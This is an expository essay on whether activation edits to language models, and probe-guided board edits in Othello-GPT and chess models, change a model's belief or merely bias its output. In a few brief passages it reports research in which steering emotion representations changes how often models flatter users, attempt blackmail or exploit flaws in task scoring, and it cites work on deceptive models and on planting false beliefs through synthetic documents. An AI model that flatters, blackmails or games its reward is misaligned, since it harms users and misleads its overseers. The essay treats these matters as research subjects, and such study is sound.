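# When an Activation Edit Changes a Model's Belief: Consistent Later Behavior as the Test

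## Activation edits and the question of belief

An activation edit is a change to the numbers a neural network computes while it processes an input. The edit leaves the network's weights, its permanent parameters, unchanged. Researchers use such edits to find out what the parts of a network do, and sometimes to control its output.

Suppose a language model reads a short story in which someone puts a key in the red box and leaves the blue box empty. When a researcher asks where the key is, the model answers "red". The researcher runs the story again, alters some of the model's internal numbers partway through, and this time the model answers "blue". The edit may have made the model believe that the key is in the blue box, or it may only have made the word "blue" more likely, whatever the question. To find out which, the researcher has to ask other questions, such as which box is empty.

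Belief, as the term is used here, need not involve consciousness or anything like a human mind. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look for an internal mechanism that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses to work out its output. They set four criteria for such a representation, all matters of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Some critics doubt that the idea of belief can apply to a language model at all, since it only predicts the next piece of text. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it, since humans track the truth in some domains even though evolution selected them for reproductive success. Their reply allows that a language model could have beliefs but doesn't show that any particular model does. An activation edit bears most directly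 on the use criterion, because researchers change a candidate representation and observe what the model does next.

### From tokens to activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Most current models are transformers, networks that turn each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector the network computes at each layer and token position is called an activation. In Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model, each activation has 3,584 numbers.

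Every layer does two things. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each position by itself. Both steps add their result to the vector that is already there. Writing h for the activation and leaving out some rescaling, a layer computes

h ← h + Attention(h)

h ← h + MLP(h)

The residual stream is the running vector at each position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as a shared channel that all the components read from and write to. After any layer, it equals the original token vector plus everything the attention and MLP steps have added so far. This makes the network easy to edit, because later layers process a vector added by a researcher just as they would one written by an earlier component.

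A model predicts the next token from only the final vector at the last position. Herrmann and Levinstein use the prompt "New Orleans is in", after which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability. Everything relevant to that prediction has to reach the position of "in" by the final layer. In the story of the boxes, the information about the key starts at the tokens that state it, and attention has to carry it to where the answer begins.

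Attention does this with three more vectors, a query, a key and a value, which each attention head computes from the residual stream at every position. (This kind of key is unrelated to the one in the box.) The head compares the query at the current position, q, with the key kⱼ at each position j up to and including the current one. It gives position j a weight proportional to exp(q·kⱼ/√d), where d is the length of the key vector, and returns the weighted average of the values. Since no token attends to later ones, the keys and values of past tokens never change, so the model stores them in the key-value cache and looks them up for each new token.

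### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. It is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a constant and turns the result into a prediction. In the key example, a researcher would collect activations from many stories, label each with the key's location, train the probe on some and test it on the rest. If the probe predicts the location well in the test, the activations contain information about where the key is.

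A probe's success in predicting a property from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses that property. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. The probe may also have picked up something correlated with the property, and a flexible enough probe can compute the property itself. Hewitt and Liang partly address these problems by training the same probe on random labels and comparing its accuracy there with its accuracy on the real ones. This helps against overly powerful probes, but testing whether the rest of the network uses what the probe found requires intervening on the activations.

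Interventions often show that a model does not use information that a probe can decode from it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies models that process nested brackets. Probes could recover the nesting depth, a distance measure and the top of the stack, meaning the most recent bracket still open. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, while blocking the attention link that carries the top of the stack destroyed it. The comparison is imperfect because the two interventions are of different kinds. Barez and colleagues also caution that a model can keep working after information it uses is removed, if it has a second copy elsewhere. Still, a probe for depth would have looked successful even though the model's performance does not seem to depend on the information the probe decodes.

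*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) finds that, in image models that count objects, a probe can read the count accurately from the final layer's object tokens, but these tokens have no influence on the output. The middle-layer object tokens do influence the output, although a probe can barely read the count from them.

The case closest to belief is a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) split the model's activations into many features and deleted some of them. Deleting features that both the probe and the model use flipped the output up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for features that only the probe uses and 1% for random features. So part of what the truth probe reads drives the model's answers, but a good part does not, and the probe's weights alone do not show which.

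Activation patching goes beyond reading. The researcher runs the model on a second story, identical except that the key is in the blue box, and saves the activation at some layer and position. Then, during the run on the original story, the saved activation replaces the one at the same place:

h ← h from the other run

If the answer changes from "red" to "blue", the replaced activation carried something that affects the answer. A narrower version replaces only the component of the vector that a probe reads, which makes the probe's finding testable. In both versions, the model itself produced the new value, but the surrounding activations come from a different story.

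Steering adds to the activation instead of replacing it:

h ← h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α is a number that sets its strength. Researchers commonly obtain v by averaging activations over examples with the desired property and subtracting the average over examples without it. In the box example, v would be the mean activation over blue-box stories minus the mean over red-box stories. Most steering vectors target broader traits, such as a tendency to refuse requests. Barez and colleagues count successful steering as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation, because one vector can disturb several features or produce the desired output through an unintended pathway.

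Unlike an activation edit, a weight edit rewrites some of the network's parameters, so the change outlasts the run and applies to every later prompt. The best-known methods, ROME and its successors, first locate the MLP layers that seem to supply a fact the model learned in training, then alter them so that the model gives a new answer. As with the key, it is unclear whether the edit gives the model a new fact to work from or only a new response to certain wordings.

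### How an edit reaches later words

The story of the boxes requires more than one answer from the model, so it matters how an edit at one point affects later tokens. Many steering methods avoid this issue by adding the vector again at every new token. Later behavior then isn't evidence that the effect of an edit lasts, because the method is still applying the edit.

After the edit stops, it can affect the model only through the keys and values it altered in the cache or through words the model wrote under its influence. This is because a new token enters as a vector that depends only on which token it is, and all other information reaches its position through attention.

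An activation edit can affect later tokens through the key-value cache. If a researcher edits the residual stream after layer 12 at the word "red", every layer above 12 computes that position's keys and values from the edited vector, and every later token can attend to them. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, describe this spread as vertical, up through the remaining layers, and horizontal, out to later tokens. Their method skips the vertical part by adding vectors directly to the cached keys and values, once, after the model has processed the prompt. An edit made after the last layer cannot spread through the cache because no attention step reads the stream after that layer.

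An edit can also affect later answers more simply, through the text it causes the model to write. Suppose the edit makes the model write "The key is in the blue box." This sentence is now part of the input. When someone asks which box to open, the model may well say the blue one, and it may add that the red box is empty. These answers look like the consequences of a changed belief, but an unedited copy of the model could give them after reading the same transcript. The edit may have changed only one word, and the later answers may come from ordinary reading comprehension.

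In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only the last token of a prompt that asked for drug-synthesis instructions. The model wrote "Sorry" and carried on with a full refusal, with no further intervention. In other tasks, a brief edit at the start affected how the model formatted its final answer after a long stretch of reasoning. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the edit may have caused a lasting change in the model's internal state, or that the model may have continued as it had begun, and they acknowledge that their experiments do not distinguish these possibilities.

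An experiment in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) separates the effect of a model's words from the effect of its stored activations. The steering vector represents valence, roughly how good or bad a state is. A model wrote six passages about each of two zones with meaningless labels, with steering for one zone and without it for the other, and then chose a zone with the steering off. Berg and Kaiser measured its preference (the log probability of the steered zone's label minus that of the other) using the cache of activations left from the steered run. They then reran the same transcript without steering to build a fresh cache and measured the preference again. Any preference that remains with the fresh cache comes from the words, and the difference between the two measurements comes from the stored activations. In a second version, the model wrote everything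 unsteered and steering was applied only while it rebuilt its cache, so the words could not carry the effect. In five of the seven models tested, both the words and the stored activations shifted the choice.

Sometimes little of an edit's effect seems to pass through the cache. The method in *VERS* (2026) shortens a model's reasoning by steering it, at paragraph breaks, away from starting the next paragraph with second thoughts. It cut answer length by 43% on easy arithmetic problems. To see how much of the effect passes through the cache, the paper holds the text fixed and computes the ratio between each token's probability with and without the edits, over 789 answers and 1.93 million tokens. The median ratio was 793 for tokens directly after an edited break. It was 1.00 for all other tokens, which the edits could reach only through the cache, and 99.1% of those ratios lay between 0.8 and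 1.2. Each edit seems to redirect the opening of a paragraph, and the model then continues from what it has written.

The two results probably differ largely because Berg and Kaiser steered whole passages, while *VERS* steered only the breaks between paragraphs. The papers also use different vectors and measures, so the comparison is loose. They do show that one cannot assume either route, and that it is easy to check. For the boxes, the simplest precaution is to ask each follow-up question in a separate run, with the edit in place and no earlier "blue" in the transcript.

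### What a changed answer can mean

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) describes three interpretations of a successful edit, each requiring more evidence than the one before.

The least demanding explanation is output bias, meaning that the edit made the model more likely to say "blue" without giving it any new information to use. One can test for a direct effect by applying the edit at the very end of the network, where the only computation left is the conversion into token probabilities. A model biased toward "blue" will also tend to say "blue" when asked which box is empty, which is wrong if the key has moved to the blue box.

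A stronger claim is that the edit changed later computation. The researcher edits an activation before some of the layers, and the behavior changes because of what those layers do with it. This can happen without the model representing the key as being in the blue box. For example, the edit might have weakened attention to the sentence about the red box, so the model answered "blue" because it was the only other color in the story. A successful patch or steering vector in the middle of a network usually shows only that the edit changed later computation.

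The strongest claim about an activation edit is that it changed the state the model represents. To support this claim, Shih and colleagues require that later computation use the new value as the thing it is supposed to represent. The test is to write in the new value, vary what happens next in the story, and check the model's answer each time. If someone then empties the blue box into a drawer, the model should say the key is in the drawer. If they empty the red box instead, it should say the key is still in the blue box. The test includes both cases because an edit that only makes the model favor one word cannot produce both answers.

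Real results can fall between these categories. When Berg and Kaiser changed their final question from which zone to continue in to which zone to avoid, the steering effect reversed in every model that had shown one. If steering had only pushed the model toward the steered zone's label, it would have favored that label under both questions, so later computation must have combined the stored trace with the question. It is harder to say whether the trace is a represented state, because no rule determines what should follow from a zone being good. Such a rule does exist for a key in a box, which goes wherever the box's contents go.

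## What an edit must do to count as changing a belief

Judging whether an edit changed a belief requires a view of what makes a state a belief. The test rests on the view that a state is the belief that the key is in the blue box partly because of its effects. Someone with that belief will look in the blue box for the key, say that the red box is empty, and expect the key to disappear if someone carries the blue box away. A state with none of these effects would be hard to recognize as that belief.

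Applied to activation edits, the argument goes like this:

1. What makes an internal state a particular belief is partly its role in inference and action.
2. For a belief about a situation that can change, this role includes combining with news of what happens next to give a belief about the new situation.
3. So if an edit replaces one such belief with another, the model's later inferences and actions should become the ones that the new belief supports.
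4. If they don't, and the model would normally have drawn those inferences, the edit didn't replace the belief.

Most of the disagreement is about the first premise, and even people who accept it disagree about what the role is. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, doesn't settle whether an AI system has beliefs until someone specifies the role. Systems built on language models can have beliefs if the role consists of dispositions to behave and think in certain ways, but perhaps not if it has to match a scientific theory of human cognition.

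*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in taking the more liberal view that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behavior by treating it as an agent with that belief. The rival, representational view requires an internal structure that stands for the thing believed.

Looking only at behavior has a well-known weakness, which Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) illustrate in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* with a program that could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences. They note that it seems unhelpful to credit that program with a model of the game. They define a world model by what is inside the network. Roughly, a simple function must map the activations to the state of the world. But their definition covers only the current state and leaves the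 effects of actions to future work.

An activation edit draws on both approaches. The researcher picks out an internal structure and changes it, then uses the model's behavior to learn what role the structure plays. The lookup table would fail at the first step because it contains no representation of the board to change.

Showing that a structure affects behavior is easier than showing that it plays the role of a belief. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, the model said it was the bridge when asked about its physical form. Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence for something like a concept, which seems fair. But a concept isn't yet a belief, because nothing follows from "Golden Gate Bridge"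 until someone says something about it. There are therefore no consequences to check the model's answers against, as there are for the claim that the key is in the blue box.

### Why one belief is hard to attribute alone

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis argues that a system counts as Karl's beliefs and desires only if it more or less fits our common-sense theory of persons. The theory's Rationalization Principle requires the beliefs and desires to give good reasons for what Karl does. Its Principle of Charity requires them to be roughly what we would have believed and wanted given Karl's evidence and training.

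A single action is weak evidence of what someone believes. If Karl walks over to the blue box, he may think the key is there and want it, or he may think the box is empty and want somewhere to put his hat. We can only tell which from the rest of his behavior. Donald Davidson held a stronger view, that isolated "beliefs" that fail to cohere with one another are not really beliefs at all. Herrmann and Levinstein cite this view in support of their coherence criterion. According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Davidson thought that attributing beliefs correctly requires sensitivity to norms of coherence and rationality.

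If a model has read that the key went into the red box, the principle of charity would have us attribute the belief that the key is there. An edit may be meant to make the model believe the key is somewhere else, but what the model has read doesn't support that belief. The case for attributing the new belief therefore has to come entirely from what the model does after the edit. This is a reason to ask for more evidence from later behavior than we would for a model that had simply read that the key went somewhere else.

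In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether language models have anything systematic enough for this kind of interpretation. They used three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. In each setting, they asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases. The models had to give a probability for some questions and make a decision or a bet for others. Smolin and Wilder used some of the answers to infer a single number per case, the model's degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the other answers.

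For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time and explained 60 to 90% of the variation. Allowing a second number per case did not detectably improve them. Weaker models were much less predictable. Smolin and Wilder didn't edit the models, so their result doesn't show what inside the models makes them predictable. But it suggests that a change in a capable model's belief should be visible in many kinds of answer.

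### What the four criteria add

Herrmann and Levinstein apply their four criteria to a candidate representation together with a method of decoding it, such as a probe. They argue that no criterion is sufficient alone.

Accuracy requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. But many properties coincide with truth on any usable dataset. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein took probes that scored over 80% on common facts and added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes' accuracy fell to between 40 and 60%.

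Coherence requires the beliefs to be roughly consistent, to extend to combinations of sentences, and to stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence without changing its meaning. This requirement is also too weak, because "most Westerners believe it" could be coherent enough to pass, and so could "true at world *w*", where *w* is some world other than ours.

Uniformity means that the same way of decoding works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein treat it as a practical requirement, since without it nobody could read the model's beliefs on a new topic. They also mention weak evidence against it. The direction that separates true from false seems to differ even between affirmative and negative statements about cities.

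A model uses a representation, in the required sense, only if it relies on it in a role appropriate for belief. In their illustration, someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. A researcher then pushes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation.

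The words "appropriate for belief" matter because a representation can have large, systematic effects on behavior without there being any fact for it to get right. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the four criteria to representations of emotion in language models and finds that use has the strongest support. Changing these representations changes how often a model flatters users, attempts blackmail or exploits flaws in how a task is scored, but accuracy has no direct analogue for them.

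Herrmann and Levinstein admit that it is hard to test in general whether a model uses a belief, because nobody knows the overall algorithm that turns beliefs into text. A deceptive model also does better with true beliefs, but its output differs from an honest model's. This problem is smaller in a world with a known transition rule, because there is one right answer for a given state and operation, and the researcher can check in advance that the model normally gives it. Accuracy then has a slightly odd meaning, since after a successful edit the model should make the same mistakes about the original story as a person who thought the key was in the blue box.

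### The test, worked through

Let s be the state before the edit, s̃ the state the edit is meant to write, a the operation that comes next, and T the transition rule, so that T(s, a) is the state that results from applying a to s. The researcher makes the edit, describes the operation, and records the model's answer y. Two rates matter:

edited-world agreement = P(y = T(s̃, a))

original-world agreement = P(y = T(s, a))

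Selectivity is the first minus the second. It ranges from −1 to 1 and covers only trials where the two worlds give different answers. Shih and colleagues' main measure in their state-tracking experiments has this form.

In the box example, the original state is "red" and the edit is meant to make it "blue". Next, someone either shakes the boxes, which leaves the key where it is, or swaps their contents. Then the researcher asks where the key is.

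| Next operation | Original world | Edit that changes the state | Edit that biases the model toward "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shake | red | blue | blue |
| Swap the contents | blue | red | blue |

With the state change, the model gives the edited world's answer after both a shake and a swap, so its edited-world agreement is 100%, its original-world agreement is 0% and its selectivity is 1. With the bias, the model gives the edited world's answer after a shake but the original world's answer after a swap. If there are as many shakes as swaps, both rates are 50% and selectivity is 0. An edit with no effect has a selectivity of −1.

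The balance between operations affects the scores. If nine in ten trials were shakes, the bias toward "blue" would reach 90% agreement and a selectivity of 0.8, so it would look like a fairly successful state change.

Averages can also make a real but unreliable change of state look like a bias. An edit that changes the state completely in half the runs and does nothing in the rest also scores 50% and 0 on balanced trials. Splitting the results by operation separates the two cases, because the bias is right every time after a shake and never after a swap, while the unreliable edit is right half the time after each.

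But this example has only two possible answers, so an edit could reach a selectivity of 1 just by making the model reverse whatever it was about to say. The model would say "blue" after a shake and "red" after a swap without representing the key as being anywhere new. One remedy is to allow a third answer, like the drawer in the earlier example. If someone empties the blue box into the drawer, a model that represents the key as being in the blue box should say "the drawer", but one that merely reverses its usual answer, "red", would say "blue".

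Another remedy is to use an operation that makes the two worlds the same. If someone finds the key, wherever it is, and puts it in the red box, a model whose state has changed should say "red", while one that reverses its answers will again say "blue". These trials can't count toward the selectivity score, but they are still worth running.

### Further demands

To count as changing a belief, an edit should do more than score well on the next step. The new state should also last as long as the model would normally keep track of it. If the edited model follows the rule 90% of the time at each step, independently, it will get five steps in a row right in only 59% of runs. That may or may not count against the edit, since an unedited model also makes mistakes over long sequences. Checking each intermediate state helps because, in a world with two boxes, a second error can cancel the first and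 leave the final state correct.

The edit should also leave the model's beliefs about unrelated facts unchanged. If the red box held a coin as well as the key, and the edit was meant to move only the key, the model should still place the coin in the red box. Questions about the past need some care, because a model that takes the key to be in the blue box now could still correctly report that someone put it in the red box earlier in the story. For stored facts, such as which country a city is in, it is much harder to say what else should change.

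The model's answers should also agree across different forms of question. A model that says the key is in the blue box should also advise someone looking for it to open the blue box, and should bet that the key is there. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models' answers can shift with the framing of a decision even when they seem to reflect a single underlying number. Some disagreement between question forms may therefore have nothing to do with the edit, so the edited model should be compared with an unedited model that has read the blue-box story.

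A direct question also shows only how strongly the model favors a claim considered alone. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) measure how well a belief holds up against the other claims a model accepts or at least hasn't rejected. For a believed claim P, stability is the fraction of those other claims x for which Pr(P | x), the probability of P given x, stays above the model's threshold for belief. A model might support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally, but if it also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, the second belief is more fragile.

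Dies and colleagues estimated these probabilities with probes in 12 models across three subjects. Among beliefs matched on strength, the less stable ones changed more under conversational challenge in 83.3% of model-subject combinations. The probes may partly be picking up properties of the sentences themselves, as they acknowledge, but the same idea applies to edits. Suppose an edit makes the model favor "the key is in the blue box" but leaves its belief that "there is something in the red box" unchanged. If the key is the only object in the story, the two beliefs conflict, and a direct question about the key wouldn't reveal this.

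Finally, control edits should not make the model answer as though the key had moved. One control is a random change of the same size. A stricter control is an edit built the same way from stories that differ in something irrelevant, such as the color of the table. If either control also produces the moved-key answers, the researcher hasn't found anything specific to the key's location. Passing all these checks still wouldn't show that the edit worked through the model's usual mechanism.

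### Fragmented beliefs

People often fail to draw the consequences of what they believe. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes someone who knows that a desktop computer needs electricity but goes upstairs to check email on one after a power cut turns off the television. Lewis once believed that the train tracks in Princeton ran north–south, that Nassau Street ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. Philosophers who think that beliefs come in fragments explain such failures by saying that different situations make different beliefs available. If they are right, an edited model that says "blue" and then gets the swap wrong might have the new belief but fail to use it.

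This is a good objection to the claim that beliefs must be coherent across all situations, and I don't think anyone should hold a model to that standard. But the fragmentation view also has limits. In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) describe Jack, who can give Beatrice Ogden's apartment number when he hears her name but can't recall her name when he hears the number. They represent him with an access table, which lists the information available to him in each kind of situation. They warn against dividing the situations too finely, because the table would then merely list his dispositions and explain nothing. In the boxes example, if "asked about the key after a shake" had its own row, a bare tendency to say "blue" would count as a belief.

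Elga and Rayo's later theory, in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), still requires local coherence, under which obvious logical information becomes available as a person's attention shifts. The key's location after a swap plausibly counts as an obvious consequence, at least for a model that can do the task at all.

An experiment can settle this. A researcher can give an unedited model the story in which the key really is in the blue box and ask it the same questions. If it answers correctly, its beliefs about boxes aren't fragmented in a way that would excuse the edited model's failures. The comparison also addresses the alternative explanation in *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, which attributes such failures to limits on processing instead of divisions between beliefs. If the unedited model fails too, the researcher should drop the trial because it provides no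 evidence about the edit.

Sometimes an intervention changes how a model uses a claim in one task but not in another. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a model on documents that described gravity as following an inverse cube law. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticize a text containing the law, it could identify the law as false. An accurate report of this result would list the uses that changed, since it would be wrong to say either that the training changed nothing or simply that the model now believes in inverse cube gravity.

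### Suppositions

Conversely, a model could pass the test without believing anything new, as two-year-olds can when they pretend. In a 1988 experiment described in Futility Closet's *Pretending the Truth* (2020), the psychologist Alan Leslie had children fill two toy cups with imaginary juice or tea. He then turned one cup upside down, shook it and put it back. All ten children pointed to that cup as the empty one, although both had been empty throughout. They applied the right transition rule to a state that existed only in the game.

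Nichols and Stich's *A cognitive theory of pretense* explains pretense by a separate workspace in the mind, the Possible World Box, whose representations can have the same content as beliefs. If a language model has anything similar, an edit could write "the key is in the blue box" there, and later computation could update it correctly without the model believing it. Herrmann and Levinstein's "true at world *w*" raises the same problem for coherence as a test of belief.

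This is a practical concern with language models because, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes, they readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to role-play. Slocum and colleagues wrote system prompts to convince a 70-billion-parameter Llama model of false claims, for example that cakes usually bake at 450°F, not 350°F. The model then used the claims in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. But when told to answer according to what it actually believed, it endorsed them much less often, and it often gave them up in debates with a second model. Models that learned the same claims from training on synthetic documents mostly kept them, except the most implausible ones.

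The difference between supposing and believing lies largely in how far a state's influence extends. A child who pretends that a cup is full doesn't look for a cloth when it tips over. To test an edited model, a researcher can tell it to set aside anything it is only imagining, or give it a decision outside the pretense that depends on the edited value. The value is a supposition if it guides the model only during the pretense, but if it guides everything, including the answer to "what do you really think?", then on the pragmatic view nothing distinguishes it from a belief. Someone with a representational view could still distinguish the two by where the model stores the value.

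The story of the boxes is fiction, so a model that answers "red" doesn't have to believe that the key exists. An edit can change only what the model takes to be true in the story. Another possible explanation is that the edit started a separate line of thought about what would happen if the key were in the blue box. Asking "where is the key in this story?" and "where would it be if someone had put it in the blue box?" in separate runs, with various operations, may help distinguish the two explanations.

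An edit may have changed a model's belief even if the model abandons the new answer when challenged. The prompt still includes the statement that the key went into the red box, and the model could reasonably correct itself after looking back at it, as a person would. A challenge is more informative if it asks for a sincere answer without pointing to the contrary evidence.

### The current situation and lasting knowledge

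A model's belief about the key comes from the prompt and is gone when the conversation ends, while its belief that Paris is in France comes from training and is available in every conversation. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model's beliefs can change when training updates its weights or when it takes in new information from a prompt, and that a standard transformer carries nothing it learns from a prompt into the next conversation.

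An activation edit can change what a model believes only during one run, even when the edit concerns a stored fact. A lasting change requires editing the weights. For example, if a researcher edits the activations so that the model places Paris in Italy, and the model then recommends Italian phrasebooks to visitors, the edit may well have changed a belief for that conversation. In the next conversation, without the edit, the model will place Paris in France again.

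Smolin and Wilder ask whether a belief belongs to the base model or to an instance, meaning the model together with the text it has processed so far. They let models reason for a while, split the run into branches, and compared the beliefs they elicited from branches with the same beginning. Beliefs changed meaningfully during reasoning, so it is sometimes useful to attribute them to the instance. An activation edit targets an instance in this sense.

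The two kinds of belief therefore need different tests of persistence. After an activation edit, the new belief should appear in later steps of the same run, and after a weight edit, it should appear in new conversations with different wording. It is also harder to determine what should follow from a weight edit. The contents of two boxes obey an exact rule, but there is no comparable rule for working out what else would be true if Paris were in Italy, such as whether the French government would sit in another city or the border would have moved.

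## Editing the board inside a game-playing model

Board games let researchers try the test on a larger world than two boxes, because exact rules still determine what follows from each situation. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of one or more of the opponent's discs, along a row, column or diagonal, between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then flip to the player's color.

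Suppose a row contains a black disc, then two white discs, then an empty square. Black can play on the empty square because the new disc would trap both white ones. If the second white disc were black, Black could no longer use that row to play there, because the disc next to the empty square would be black. White could play there, trapping the changed disc between the new white disc and the remaining one. Each disc also lies on a column and on diagonals, so changing its color can change which moves are legal elsewhere on the board.

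### Othello-GPT and its board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, one token per move, with no mention of a board, colors or rules, and the model learned to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. It hadn't simply memorized games, because a version trained without games that opened on C5, which make up a quarter of all possible games, still predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

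Beckmann and Queloz compare such a model to a crow that calls out legal Othello moves and has laid out seeds in the pattern of the board. The crow might use the seeds to work out its calls, or the seeds might be unrelated to them. The obvious test is to swap one seed and see whether the next call changes.

To look for a representation of the board in the model, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

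They then used the probe to change a disc. Let x be the activation at the latest move, and let L measure how far the probe's reading of x is from the board they want, which differs from the real one in a single disc. They repeatedly applied the step

x′ ← x − α ∂L/∂x

The gradient ∂L/∂x points in the direction in which L rises fastest, so subtracting a small multiple α of it moves the activation toward one that the probe decodes as the new board. This calculation doesn't use the legal moves on that board. If the model's predictions change to match those moves, the rest of the network must have produced that change from the edited activation.

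The test used 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't. For an edited board with N legal moves, Li and colleagues took the model's top N predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. Without the edit, the model averaged 2.68 errors on the reachable boards and 2.59 on the unreachable ones. With the edit, the averages were 0.12 and 0.06. Because the number of predictions equals the number of legal moves, each illegal prediction displaces a legal move and counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 therefore means about 60 illegal predictions across the 1,000 reachable boards.

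The unreachable boards are a stricter test of whether the model relies on memorized moves. No game in the training data could have contained one, so memorizing which moves tend to follow which positions would not help. The model would have to work out the legal moves from the discs on the board.

### Why the edit had to be repeated

Li and colleagues edited activations only at the position of the latest move, and they got the best results when they repeated the edit after every layer from the fourth to the eighth. The positions of earlier moves still hold activations computed from the real game, and attention in later layers brings that information back. In one case from their appendix, they edited the disc on C4 after the fifth layer, and the probe decoded the new color. After the next layer, it decoded the original color again. They repeated the edit at later layers, and eventually the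 original color stopped returning.

In their 2025 paper on world models, Li and colleagues explain this by comparing the residual stream to scratch paper. Several layers gradually write the board there, and several use it along the way, so a researcher may be able to read the board at one layer but have to change it at many. They also suggest that a future method could have a strong effect by editing one layer at every token position instead of only the last.

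Because the edit had to be repeated, the original result is weaker evidence of a changed belief. If a person has to keep putting the swapped seed back each time the crow corrects it, the crow's next call shows that it uses the seeds, but not that it has accepted the new arrangement. The correction is reasonable, since the list of moves still supports the old board.

Later work shows that a single edit at one layer can be enough. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained an Othello model of the same design and edited it this way. They looked only at squares whose legality the edit should change and scored the predictions from −1 (matching the original board) to +1 (matching the edited one). A linear edit scored +0.82 and worked about equally well on reachable and unreachable boards. Edits worked best after the fourth or fifth layer and failed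 from the sixth onward.

That late failure matters because an edit that only pushed the model toward certain moves should work well close to the output. Li and colleagues also found that editing only the deepest layers changed the probe's output without properly changing the moves. They think too few layers remained to compute the edit's consequences. Both results are evidence against output bias and suggest that the middle layers represent the board and that later layers use this representation to compute legal moves.

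### A simpler edit, and chess

Linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labeled discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. With these labels, a linear probe was up to 99.6% accurate. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at several layers.

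This edit left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 with no edit. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, with 0.02 errors. Like Li and colleagues, they had to edit several layers. They suggest this is because information from earlier layers persists in the stream or because the model repairs its computation after an edit.

The linear version gives another reason to doubt that the edit only pushes the model toward certain squares. It uses the same direction for a given disc on every board, but the correct effect depends on the other discs. Changing the disc on C4 may make a move legal in one game, make the same move illegal in another, and change nothing in a third. A fixed preference for some squares couldn't produce all three results, so the later layers must combine the edited disc with the others.

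*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports that the method did poorly on an Othello model trained on human games. Karvonen suspected that the dataset was too small and trained models on the text of 16 million human chess games. In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece the model was about to move, subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on its square from the model's activations, and sampled five moves. In the larger model, 92.0% of these moves were legal on the board with that piece removed, compared with 40.5% without the edit.

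These percentages are less impressive than they look, because removing a piece leaves most other moves legal, so an edit that only discouraged the planned move would also score well. Better evidence is that the share of moves that were illegal on the original board rose from 0.1% to 14.6% after the edit, while only 8.0% were illegal on the edited board. So at least 6.6% of the moves were legal only with the piece gone, such as moving another piece onto its square, and discouraging the planned move wouldn't explain those.

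Karvonen also edited one layer at a time in the smaller model. At the best layer, 85.5% of moves were legal on the edited board, close to the 90.4% for editing several layers. At the last layer, 42.5% were legal, hardly better than the 41.0% with no edit, which matches the pattern in Othello. In one example, though, removing a pawn also made the probe's reading of the other pawns less distinct.

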